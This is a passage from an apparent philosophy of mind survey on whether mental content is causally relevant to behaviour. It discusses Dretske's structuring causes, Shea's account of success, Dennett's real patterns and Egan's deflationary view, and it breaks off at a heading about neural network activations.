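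The obvious objection is that two physically identical brain states will do the same things, however neuroscientists classify them. Figdor thinks the whole debate may depend on this intuition, and challenges it with molecules that are mirror images of each other. One form of the drug ketamine is an anaesthetic, while its mirror image is a stimulant that can cause mental disturbances. Both have the same atoms joined in the same way. Figdor argues that whether an object is left-handed or right-handed depends on the space it is in, so handedness is not purely internal. The letters "b" and "d" are mirror images on a page, but lifting the "b" off the page and flipping it over would turn it into a "d".

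The comparison with Oscar and his twin fails in an important respect. Replacing one form of ketamine with the other in the same patient changes the effect, but if we replace Oscar with his twin in the same kitchen, the arm still goes up. Chemists have a causal reason to distinguish the two molecules, and nobody has found a similar reason to say that the twins' neural structures differ. Figdor claims only that the computational theory is compatible with wide content having effects, and that may be right.

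### Wide causes and longer stretches of behaviour

Yablo thinks the locality argument relies on superproportionality, and he rejects that requirement as too strict. He adapts an argument from Bertrand Russell. Once the flame on a fuse has reached the gunpowder, it makes no further difference whether anyone lit the fuse. If causes had to make a difference over and above everything else that leads to the effect, lighting the fuse would not be a cause of the explosion, and no cause could come before its effect. So we should not dismiss wide content as a cause just because an internal state would have been enough.

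This is right, but a burning fuse is an effect of someone's lighting it and passes on the influence of the lighting, whereas Oscar's internal state is not an effect of his belief's being about water. So we need a positive reason to think wide content is a cause, and Yablo suggests a few.

An effect can depend on a match between a person's thoughts and the world. Suppose Yablo wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He believes that salty snacks make people thirsty, and they do. But he would still have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks, or if the facts and his beliefs had both been different but still matched. His particular beliefs are therefore too specific to be the best candidate for the cause.

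An effect can also depend on a person's keeping track of something. Yablo catches a ball because he sees it. An experience just like seeing it, even one that happened to get the ball's position right, would have been less useful to him, because someone who sees a ball can notice where it goes next. In this case the connection with the world affects movement too. At any one instant, the player's internal state determines what his muscles do. But over the next second, light from the ball keeps changing that state, so a player who was only hallucinating would soon move differently.

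In Lalor's slower example, Theo wants to buy briquets for his grill, but he could not recognise one and does not know that they consist of compressed coal dust. He finds a dealer in the phone book and takes what the dealer sells him. If his community had used "briquets" for some other fuel, his desire would have had a different content, and he would have come home with that fuel after making the same first movements. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of Theo's desire depend on the phone book and the dealer as well as on his brain. This requires no action at a distance, since Theo, the book and the dealer affect one another in ordinary physical ways. As in the quiz show, though, the community's use of the word, rather than the content of Theo's desire, may determine what he ends up with.

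### Explaining why behaviour succeeds

In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) grants that a description of a system's internal states and bodily movements can be causally complete without mentioning content, but he thinks content is needed to explain how the system deals with its environment.

Suppose a rat has learned that food is at the end of the left-hand passage of a maze. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the food there or move it to the right-hand passage. The food is in a sealed box, so the rat cannot smell it. The rat starts in the same internal state on both kinds of trial and runs down the left-hand passage with the same movements, but it eats only if the experimenter has left the food there.

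The coin toss changes whether the rat's representation is true, and this changes whether the rat succeeds. By Woodward's standard, the relation between the rat's internal state and the maze is causally relevant to its success, though not to its movements. *Structural representations* applies the same idea of intervention to maps in the brain, and argues that a map's similarity to the territory can be causally relevant to how well an animal gets around.

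A critic could explain the result without mentioning content. Nerve signals moved the rat's legs, its legs took it down the left-hand passage, and the food was or was not there. For a single run, this explanation seems complete. It is less satisfying when a rat reaches food from many starting points by many routes, because the critic then needs a different chain of nerve signals for each route. The rat's correct representation of where the food is would be common to all these runs.

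Egan reports that in 2018 Shea defined a system's "task functions" as outcomes that the system produces robustly and that it either was designed to produce or has come to produce stably through evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. For an internal state to represent something, it must also stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit in performing such a function. For example, the state might reliably go with being at a certain place in the maze.

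Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a problem for theories that define content by its link with success. If a representation's content is just whatever condition would make the resulting behaviour succeed, it is hardly informative to say that the rat succeeded because it represented the maze correctly. This resembles Fodor's complaint about reaching for water and the doctors' "dormitive virtue". *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that even these theories can support good explanations of success. Shea has a further answer because he also requires the exploitable relation. Researchers can check whether a state in the rat's brain correlates with a certain place before they know whether the rat will find food, so it is a real discovery that rats with accurate states of this kind usually find it.

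## Did learning wire the brain as it did because of what its states mean?

Shea grants that a state in a rat's brain can move the rat's legs without the state's content contributing. Dretske granted this too in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, but he also asked why the state causes that movement rather than another or none. He thought that in animals that learn, it does so partly because of what it means.

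### Triggering causes and structuring causes

When someone moves a computer mouse, the cursor moves. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, calls moving the mouse the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, because it sets the process off. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they make moving the mouse move the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume.

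*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) gives the example of a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and current reaches the door's motor. Someone could know all this and still wonder why the thermostat runs the garage door and not the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the friend set it up that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

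Dretske applied the distinction to behaviour, which he did not equate with bodily movement. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but she has not moved it. She moves it only if something inside her causes the movement. Write C for the internal state and M for the movement. For Dretske, Bonnie's behaviour is not M but a process that includes both:

C's causing M.

A physiologist can explain M by citing C's electrical and chemical properties. Dretske thought that C's meaning explains why C causes M in this person. If so, the two explanations are of different things and need not compete in the way Kim's exclusion argument requires.

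In *Mental Causation* (1999), Dretske accepted that meaning depends on things outside the thinker and that causes act through their internal properties. He argued that these claims make meaning epiphenomenal only if reasons also cause the behaviour they explain, which he denied. On his account, a reason is part of the behaviour it explains, as the first lap is part of a race, so it does not cause that behaviour.

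### How a bird's brain state comes to represent butterflies

One of Dretske's examples is a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies. Monarchs feed on milkweed and store a noxious substance from it, so they taste foul. Let C now be the state of the bird's visual system when it sees a monarch, and let M be its turning away. Dretske's account then goes as follows:

1. C indicates noxious butterflies. It does so even before the bird has eaten one, when C does not yet make the bird turn away.
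2. The bird eats some of these butterflies and finds them foul. After that, C causes M. Dretske says that learning has "recruited" C as a cause of M, and that this happened because of what C indicates.
3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating noxious butterflies, and so comes to represent them.
4. What C indicated therefore helps to explain why C causes M.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives Dretske's strict definition of indication. C indicates a condition F when

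P(F | C and K) = 1,

where K stands for certain fixed background conditions. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. In their example, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. Neither fact depends on anyone's interpreting the ring.

On the strict definition, a state cannot indicate something that is absent. A representation can be wrong, however, and Dretske used functions to explain how. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank even when it is stuck. Similarly, the viceroy is a butterfly that evolved to look like the monarch but does not store the noxious substance. When a viceroy puts the bird into state C, the bird turns away from a harmless insect, and C misrepresents it. (If there were already viceroys around while the bird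 was learning, C was not a perfect sign of monarchs, so the strict definition would have to exclude them through K.)

Dretske gave desires a role in step 2. According to Ludwig, Dretske identified a basic desire for some result with the tendency to connect an indicator to a movement when the movement brings about that result. So the bird's desire to avoid the foul taste also helps explain why C causes M.

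Physiologists have found something similar to recruitment in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Lockery and Stich describe experiments in which researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. That neuron then produced a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired neuron did not. The researchers traced the change to the synapse between the sensory neuron and the neuron that moves the gill. Learning only strengthened this existing synapse, but Dretske's theory does not require learning to create new connections.

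### A designer, natural selection and learning

Learning is not the only process that can connect an indicator to an effect:

| Source of the wiring | Example | Why the indicator has its effect |
|---|---|---|
| A designer | A thermostat that turns on a furnace | An engineer knew that the metal strip bends with the temperature |
| Natural selection | The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer | Earlier plants with this wiring reproduced more successfully |
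| Individual learning | A bird that avoids monarchs | C went with foul-tasting butterflies in this bird's own past |

The engineer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. But as Lockery and Stich observe, this explanation relies on the engineer's beliefs and goals, which it leaves unexplained. An engineer who wrongly believed that some other part responded to the temperature might have connected that part to the furnace instead.

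The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in summer, had no designer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that it must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Dretske excluded such cases on the grounds that natural selection explains why a population contains certain individuals, not why any one of them is as it is. If a choir admits only people who can read music, that policy explains why everyone in the choir can read music, but it doesn't explain why Alice can, since she learned from her grandmother. Likewise, selection explains why today's gilias change colour in summer, but each gilia does so because of its genes.

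In the bird's case, the correlation and the change in wiring belong to the same animal. If C had correlated with tasty butterflies, this bird would have learned to eat them. Dretske therefore thought that a state's meaning explains the system's own behaviour only through learning.

Dennett objected that it is unclear why the wiring must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One reply, which Butlin calls simple but unsatisfying, is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. The oddness of calling a plant an agent doesn't show that the correlation with the season has no part in explaining the plant's wiring. Dretske's point about populations is a better reply. If the gilia's ancestors had lacked that correlation, this plant would probably never have existed, whereas the bird would still have existed but learned something different. Even so, it is not obvious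 why a correlation among a plant's ancestors should explain its wiring any less than a correlation in a bird's youth explains the bird's.

### Which butterflies does the state represent?

A state can indicate many things at once. Some monarchs have not stored the noxious substance, so Lockery and Stich ask whether C represents monarchs, only noxious monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys. Dretske answers that C represents whichever of these explains its recruitment. Since only noxious monarchs taste foul, C represents noxious monarchs.

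Lockery and Stich object with the example of a rat that presses a lever when a light flashes. Pressing produces food only during a flash, and not during every flash. Dretske's reasoning implies that the rat's internal state represents only the flashes during which pressing produces food. But the rat cannot tell these flashes from the others and presses during both, so it seems to have learned about the light. If we say instead that the state represents everything that triggers it, then the bird's state also represents viceroys, and the bird makes no mistake when it avoids one.

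People's beliefs are also more specific than this method allows. Someone can believe that the gem in a ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's theory is a poor model of human belief, though they think he found a useful kind of explanation for animal behavior.

Litch, in *Identity Conditions for Indicator State Types within Dretske's Theory of Psychological Content*, raises the earlier question of which of the bird's states count as instances of C. If C is an exact pattern of sensory input, it will occur too rarely for the bird to learn from it, because the bird rarely sees two butterflies from the same angle in the same light. Its content will also include irrelevant details such as the lighting. If C is instead any state that indicates monarchs, the theory is circular, because it identifies C by the relation to monarchs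 that it is supposed to explain. Litch thinks Dretske's theory is incomplete for this reason but can be completed.

### Does learning respond only to what is inside the head?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that learning, too, may depend only on local features of brain states. The sea slug's synapse grew stronger because certain neurons were active at certain times. If an electrode had produced the same activity without anything touching the siphon, the synapse would presumably have changed in the same way. Learning would then be unaffected by what brain states mean, just as the vending machine is unaffected by where a coin was minted.

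Dretske could answer that the wiring still depends on what the state indicates. As Litch explains, if C had indicated something else, the bird would probably have had different experiences of reward and punishment, and C would not have come to cause the same movements.

We could test whether meaning affects learning by giving some birds red pellets that taste good and others red pellets that taste foul. Only the first group would learn to eat red pellets. The pellets affect the birds' brains through local events such as the stimulation of taste receptors, but they still have an effect, just as a thermostat affects a room's temperature by controlling a boiler. So the relation between a brain state and the world can affect how a brain develops.

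Dretske's account does not help with every difference in wide content. H₂O and XYZ taste the same and quench thirst equally well, so Oscar and his twin would learn the same habits. Dretske can explain why Oscar's desire sends him to the sink rather than the refrigerator by citing the water that sinks have supplied him, but he cannot explain any part of Oscar's wiring by the fact that this water was H₂O rather than XYZ.

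Ludwig, following Kim, objects that physiologists can explain structuring causes as well as triggering ones. Every change in the bird's synapses had a physical cause, so physical and psychological explanations again seem to compete. But a full physical explanation of how the bird's brain came to be wired as it is would also have to include the butterflies and what was in them. The correlation between C and noxious butterflies could be a more general description of those physical facts. Ludwig thinks reasons could still matter if physiology explains them in the right way, as a desk's microscopic structure explains its solidity.

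### Did the meaning arrive too late?

Even if the correlation affected the wiring, the meaning may not have. Ludwig points out that, on Dretske's theory, C represents noxious butterflies only after learning has made it a cause of M. So only C's earlier correlation with the butterflies, and not its representing them, can explain how it became a cause of M.

Ludwig also sets out the problem formally. Let B be the fact that C causes some bodily movement, and let D be the fact that C indicated noxious butterflies. For Dretske, C represents noxious butterflies just in case

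B because D.

If C's representing noxious butterflies explained why C makes the bird turn away, it would also explain why C causes any movement at all. We would then have

B because (B because D).

Ludwig calls this nonsense. If a faulty wire started a fire, the house burned down because of the wire, not because the wire explains the fire.

Responding to an earlier version of Ludwig's paper at a 1991 meeting, Dretske said that representational properties can help explain behaviour by indicating which properties caused it. This is a reasonable account of why it is useful to mention representational properties. When we call a mark on someone's knee a scar, we imply that a wound caused it, but its being a scar did not cause it to appear. Ludwig replies that, on this account, meaning is not causally relevant, and we might as well mention the past correlation directly.

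Dretske could avoid the problem of timing by saying that C represents whatever it indicated in the past, whether or not learning recruited C. But almost anything that lasts for a while has indicated something, so nearly everything would represent something. Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises a similar problem for Shea and others who hold that a state's content depends on its effects. The problem is that if a state has its content because of what it does, that content cannot explain why the state does it.

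Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue in three steps that the real structuring causes are not facts about meaning:

1. If meanings are to be structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish them so finely that the result is very counterintuitive.
2. Even then, facts about what information a state carried are better candidates. Such facts are part of what gives the state its meaning, but they are distinct from its having that meaning.
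3. In the end, facts about information are not the structuring causes either. The real ones are facts of co-instantiation, such as the fact that C and a noxious butterfly occurred together.

An example makes the third step plausible. A bird enters state C whenever it sees an orange butterfly. Most orange butterflies where it lives are harmless, but the first four it catches happen to be noxious. The bird learns to turn away, even though C does not indicate noxious butterflies. If C had been a perfect sign of noxious butterflies but the bird had never caught one, it would have learned nothing. The bird therefore learns from what happens on particular occasions.

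The general correlation is still relevant, though. A loaded die can win someone money by making sixes more likely, even though a fair die would have won as much if it had happened to roll the same numbers. Similarly, a reliable link between C and noxious butterflies makes the bird more likely to have the experiences it learns from. This counts against Hofmann and Schulte's third step, but their second step is still a problem for Dretske, because the reliable link existed before C had the function of indicating anything.

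### What meaning has to do with today's behaviour

Kim, Baker, Block and the philosopher Terence Horgan were among those who responded to Dretske's theory. One common complaint was that the theory explains the wrong thing. When Oscar walks to the sink, we want to know whether the content of his desire matters now, when his brain already has the connections that make him go there.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) reports Mark Bickhard's related objection that a state's history is outside the system and so cannot play a causal role within it. The paper compares the history to the first tile in a row of dominoes, which the explanation can leave out. But the first tile is still a cause of the last one's fall. Likewise, a bird's past experience affects its behaviour through the changes that experience left in its brain. It remains doubtful whether people have this kind of influence in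 mind when they explain an action by a belief.

Ludwig objects that the same belief can lead to different actions. If you come to believe that someone has insulted you, you might return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. If learning recruited the belief because it led to one kind of movement, that does not explain why it now leads to another. Dretske could reply that learning gives a belief a role that varies with a person's other beliefs and desires. But Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could establish such a role, because rewards affect the brain only through nearby stimuli, whereas the role is supposed to depend on what the belief is about.

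Ludwig also imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing reasons, although the person has had no time to learn anything. In a more extreme case, an exact duplicate of our bird comes into existence by chance. It turns away from monarchs just as the original does, but on Dretske's theory its state C represents nothing, because the duplicate has no history of learning.

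The duplicate does not show that learning had no effect on the original bird. If wind and rain happened to carve a path exactly like one that hikers had worn into a hillside, the hikers would still have made theirs. But in both birds, the immediate reason for turning away is that C causes M. The original bird's history makes no further difference to how it moves.

In 2003, Figdor tried to extend Dretske's view to particular acts. Dretske had refused to reduce behaviour to the bodily movement that is part of it. Figdor argued that we can treat mental states with content in a similarly non-reductive way, and that their content then plays a causal role each time they cause a movement. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* also argues, against Dretske, that contents can be triggering causes. Both proposals address the right question, but anyone who accepts them has to explain what content contributes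 on a particular occasion when a duplicate without that content would make the same movement.

Dretske's theory is more successful at explaining why a state has its present causal role. Lockery and Stich imagine identical twin rats, only one of which presses a lever when a light comes on. A neuroscientist could describe every step between the light and the movement of that rat's paw. But to explain why its twin does not do the same, we also need to know about the rats' pasts and surroundings. For example, pressing the lever while the light was on may have brought food to only one of them. This explanation is causal, and it involves a relation between a brain state and something outside the brain. Lockery and Stich call such explanations "quasi-intentional", and leave it to further research whether we also need beliefs that can be false to explain what animals do.

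## Is it enough that talk of content picks out a real pattern?

Dretske looked for the effects of content in the history of a brain's wiring. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires can causally explain behaviour even if nobody ever finds a point in the brain where meaning has an effect of its own. The important question for him is whether people who attribute beliefs and desires are picking up a real pattern.

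### Predicting what a system ought to do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics to predict its behaviour. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will do what they make it reasonable to do.

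It ought to believe, roughly, the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The desires it ought to have start with basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort. We attribute a false belief only when there is a special reason for it, such as a lie or an illusion.

Suppose someone phones Mrs Gardner to say they will be home within the hour and are bringing their boss to dinner, and she asks them to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction by physics alone. The Martian has to calculate many things, including how the car will slow at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the eavesdropper's success would look like magic.

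On this view, a system believes that *p* if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour from the intentional stance includes the belief that *p*. Dennett denies that this makes a lectern a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there, but he points out that we already knew it would stay put, so the supposed belief and desire do not help us predict anything.

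### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) bases his test for patterns on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. For example, suppose a picture is made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits, one for each dot. But if every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, we can describe the whole picture more briefly by stating that rule.

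Now suppose that nine of the dots are the wrong colour. Ten bits are enough to specify the position of any dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so we can list the nine exceptions in 90 bits. If stating the rule takes 100 bits (a made-up figure), then

length of rule + length of exceptions = 100 + 90 = 190 < 900.

The pattern of black bars is real because describing the bars takes less space than listing all 900 dots. It would be real even if nobody had thought of the shorter description. Calling the picture "F" and sending only that letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the list. If a random half of the dots didn't fit the pattern, listing the exceptions would take up all the space the description had saved.

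Often we don't need the exceptions, and "black bars with 1% noise" is good enough. Dennett thinks that people who explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires likewise accept some errors in return for a description they can use quickly.

### Following a glider

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off.

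Here is what happens to one arrangement of five cells, with "#" for on and "." for off:

```
Time 0     Time 1     Time 2     Time 3     Time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The first cell in the second row is off at time 0, but three of its neighbours are on, so it is on at time 1. By time 4, the original shape has reappeared one cell lower and one cell to the right. People who play with the Game of Life call this shape a glider. As *The Existence of Software* points out, the cells stay where they are, and only the higher-level object moves.

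Suppose a glider starts near the top left corner of an otherwise empty grid of 200 by 200 cells, and we want to know where it will be after 400 ticks. Applying the rule to all 40,000 cells at every tick takes 16 million updates. Even if we check only the 25 cells in and around the glider, we need 10,000 updates. But if we track the glider, we can divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells to the right.

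This shortcut can fail, because a few stray cells in the glider's path could destroy the glider. The cell-by-cell method would still give the right answer. Generalizations about gliders therefore hold only when other things are equal, like Fodor's psychological laws.

The example also shows a weakness in the compression test. The rule of the game and the first frame make a very short description of all 400 ticks, so a description in terms of gliders is not much shorter, if at all. Its advantage is that it takes far less calculation. Dennett counts ease of calculation among the reasons for using one pattern rather than another, but this is a different virtue from being short.

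A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a universal Turing machine, so it could run a chess program. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a version that also reproduces itself. Someone who knew how to read the arrangement could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Each cell responds only to its neighbours, not to a threat to the queen. But the prediction that white will save the queen is usually right, and we could not easily reach it by looking at the cells.

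### Is a predictive pattern a causal one?

Some readers took Dennett to mean that beliefs or their contents have no causal powers. He replied that their idea of causation was too simple. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a difference in the world that makes a later difference, and experimenters can test for that effect by changing one variable at a time.

His example is a restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by read English. Changing the colour of the letters will matter much less than changing what the sign means to the people who see it. So meaning is the right thing to cite when predicting or explaining the crowd.

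The sign is a useful case because its shape and meaning can vary separately. The same shapes have different effects in the two cities, and a Japanese sign with different shapes could draw a crowd in Tokyo. But the sign's meaning makes a difference only through readers whose brains respond to its shapes in a certain way. A thought has no separate reader, so to run the same test on Oscar's mental word for water, we would have to put that word into a brain that used it differently. A critic would then say that the different use accounted for the different effect.

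Dennett (1992) gives a longer answer in *Two Black Boxes*, where he imagines two boxes connected by a wire. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, almost never the same string twice. Scientists find an ordinary computer in each box and can trace every step from button to light, but they can't work out what all the strings that cause red flashes have in common. When they alter a string at random, an amber light nearly always comes on.

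Then the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box contains a large collection of facts, which the programmers compiled separately and stored in different computer languages. Button *a* makes the first box send an English sentence that is true according to its collection, and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second box translates the sentence, checks it against its own collection, and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that is not a proper sentence. Now anyone can make the second box flash red by sending it "Whales don't fly".

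Dennett grants that all the strings that cause red flashes must share some enormously complicated syntactic property. But nobody could use that property to write new strings or to explain why button *a* goes with the red light. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, makes the same concession about physics. A long enough list of physical conditions would yield exactly the same predictions as talk of beliefs, just as some list of arrangements of particles would cover every herbivore. He thinks the list would not explain the regularity. Beings who could calculate every case would see that a red flash follows button *a*, but they would have no idea why.

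If both collections contain the same outdated fact, the second box flashes red for a false sentence, so the boxes do not show that *truth* affects the light. Dennett allows for this by considering the suggestion that red strings are those the second box "believes". This strengthens the case for content, because sentences with very different shapes produce the same flash when they fit what the box has stored. However, the complicated syntactic property belongs to exactly the same strings, so it makes the same difference to the light. The argument for preferring content is that it explains the flash better. Someone who thinks that causes must produce their effects, as Kim did, can accept this and still hold that the syntax produced the flash.

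### Shadows and gliders

A film of a car's shadow would also be easy to compress, although the shadow's earlier positions don't cause its later ones. A pattern can therefore pass the compression test without being causal, so Dennett's claim is too strong if it covers every pattern that supports predictions.

His mention of changing variables suggests a way to distinguish shadows from gliders. Removing a shadow doesn't affect where it falls later, but if we switch off a glider's five cells at tick 100, there is no glider at tick 104. Beliefs are like gliders in this respect. If someone convinces Mrs Gardner's caller that the boss has cancelled, only one person will get out of the car.

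We removed the glider by switching off cells, and convincing the caller changes neurons. Dennett would not look for a further fact about which description names the real cause. The glider is a pattern of cells, so it does not compete with them as a cause. This is a good answer for content that depends only on what is inside the head. It is less help with wide content, because Oscar's neurons, unlike the glider's cells, do not determine which pattern is there.

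### Does the pattern depend on who is looking?

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that people might be like thermostats to sufficiently clever Martians. If the Martians could predict every human movement by physics, our having beliefs would seem to be a fact about the limits of human predictors. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

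He adds that the Martians would miss something. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares in General Motors. Many other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not know this would have missed a real pattern, even though their predictions were perfect. (Jackson and Pettit would say that placing the order programs for the effect.)

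Predictors can also disagree about which pattern to use. Dennett imagines that Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Both can get rich by betting on their predictions, because Jones can make more bets in the time Brown spends calculating. Although each chooses a pattern according to his interests, his winnings don't depend on those interests. Astrologers also think they see patterns, but Dennett notes that people have made money from astrological predictions only by selling them, never by betting on them.

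In a harder case, two people attribute different beliefs to someone and predict her behavior equally well. Brown and Jones agree about most of Ella's beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a way to improve. Davidson compared such differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of stating the same facts. Dennett thinks the comparison fails, since using Fahrenheit rather than Celsius never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze. He accepts that there may be two real patterns and no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is Ella's.

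So if Brown explains Ella's order by a belief that Jones denies she has, there may be no answer to whether that belief caused it. Dennett thinks such cases matter in theory but hardly ever arise in practice for systems as complex as people. A thermostat's single state could be about the temperature of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what we connect it to. If we give the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, far fewer interpretations fit everything it does. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that we could reinterpret a person as easily as the inference device's "P", but it doesn't guarantee that only one interpretation will be left.

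### Must the pattern also be inside the head?

Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, in their brains. On this view, the brain would contain mental sentences with a definite syntax, and exceptions to our predictions would come from interference, such as slips and tiredness. Dennett agrees that this could explain the pattern but denies that it is the only possible explanation.

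He illustrates this with two programs that print black bars. One prints perfect bars and then adds random dots. The other starts with dots that are denser in some places than in others, then repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line and gives them all the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appear, although the program contains no instruction to print bars. Similarly, the definite beliefs we attribute to people might be the combined result of many brain processes, none of which corresponds to a single belief. Putting beliefs into words would then make them look more definite than they are. Evolution or learning can also lead a system to follow a good rule without storing it anywhere, as birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that no bird's brain contains.

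Block's example of a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table seems to count against relying on behaviour. The machine would seem intelligent from outside, but looking up replies takes no thought. Dennett answers that the intelligence went into making the table. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies and memorized them, the wit would still have been his own. Dennett says that in our world nobody would ever get such a table except by intelligent design.

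His answer is a plausible account of where the wit came from. But it explains the machine's behaviour by the thoughts of whoever wrote the table, and on that account the machine's present states do little except find the right entry. Two systems can therefore fit the same pattern of behaviour while differing in how, and when, thinking contributed to it. To know whether content affects a process as it happens, we also have to look inside the system.

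### Content as a gloss

Egan takes a firmer view of what is inside the head than Dennett does, and gives content less to do. She thinks a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying which mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which structures in the brain it uses. For example, on a theory by the researchers Shadmehr and Wise, part of the process of reaching for something is a subtraction:

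*X*(difference) = *X*(target) − *X*(hand).

If the hand is at (10, 20) and a glass is at (30, 50), measured in centimetres right and forward of some fixed point, subtracting the hand's position from the glass's gives (20, 30). The hand therefore has to move 20 centimetres right and 30 forward. Egan observes that a sailor could use the same subtraction to find the course from a ship to buried treasure.

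She calls the numbers or vectors in such a description mathematical content. She uses "cognitive content" for what philosophers usually mean by content, such as the position of a glass. Cognitive content belongs to a gloss, an informal description that links the computation to the task we wanted to understand. Without the gloss, we might know that the brain subtracts vectors but not see what that has to do with picking up a glass.

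Egan illustrates the gloss with an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua, which computes depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. On Earth its states correlate with the edges of objects, so scientists describe them as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently. Its states correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creature see its surroundings. The two mechanisms compute the same function in the same way, but scientists on the second planet would describe theirs as representing shadows.

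Now a publisher wants one textbook for both planets. The author writes that both mechanisms represent "edgedows", which include both edges and shadows. This is just as accurate, but readers need an appendix to find out how representing edgedows helps anyone see on their own planet. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends partly on what an audience wants explained. This holds even when the mechanism and its surroundings don't change. A biologist studying a frog's place in its environment may take one of its brain states to represent flies, while one studying how its visual system works may take the same state to represent small dark moving things.

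*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, which defends a bigger role for content, compares the gloss to marketing. The comparison is a little unfair, because facts about the world limit which glosses are acceptable. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, notes that we could not take a system's states to represent share prices unless the states tracked those prices. But she rejects the demand that a theory of representation make content causally relevant. She argues that we choose contents to summarize a state's causes and effects, which is why they look relevant. Calling the content of the frog's state "fly" highlights what normally causes the state, and calling it "frog food" highlights what happens after the frog swallows. In her view, the state itself does the causing, and "content doesn't causally explain anything".

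Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that Egan's examples support such a strong conclusion. We may be unable to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it does not follow that they represent something only relative to our interests. Orlandi also asks why attributing a belief about rain picks out the state that leads people to prepare for rain rather than one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist can answer that these people have a state that represents rain.

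Egan has an answer too, though it brings her closer to the realist. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she includes facts about an organism's normal surroundings in the computational theory itself, such as which internal structures reliably go with which external things. These facts explain why the organism succeeds. So she accepts that a relation between Visua's states and edges helps to explain how an animal on Earth finds its way around. Unlike Dretske and Shea, she does not base content on such a relation, because several contents fit it equally well. Whatever we call the relation, it helps to explain the animal's success but not its movements, as with the rat in the maze.

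Suppose neuroscientists could predict everything a driver does without mentioning beliefs. Dennett would still count "she braked because she thought the light was red" as a good causal explanation, because it captures what she has in common with drivers whose brains are in quite different states. For Egan, the sentence would be a convenient way to refer to a state that made her brake, and the neuroscientists' account would include all the causes.

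## Does training make the content of a network's activations a cause of what it does?
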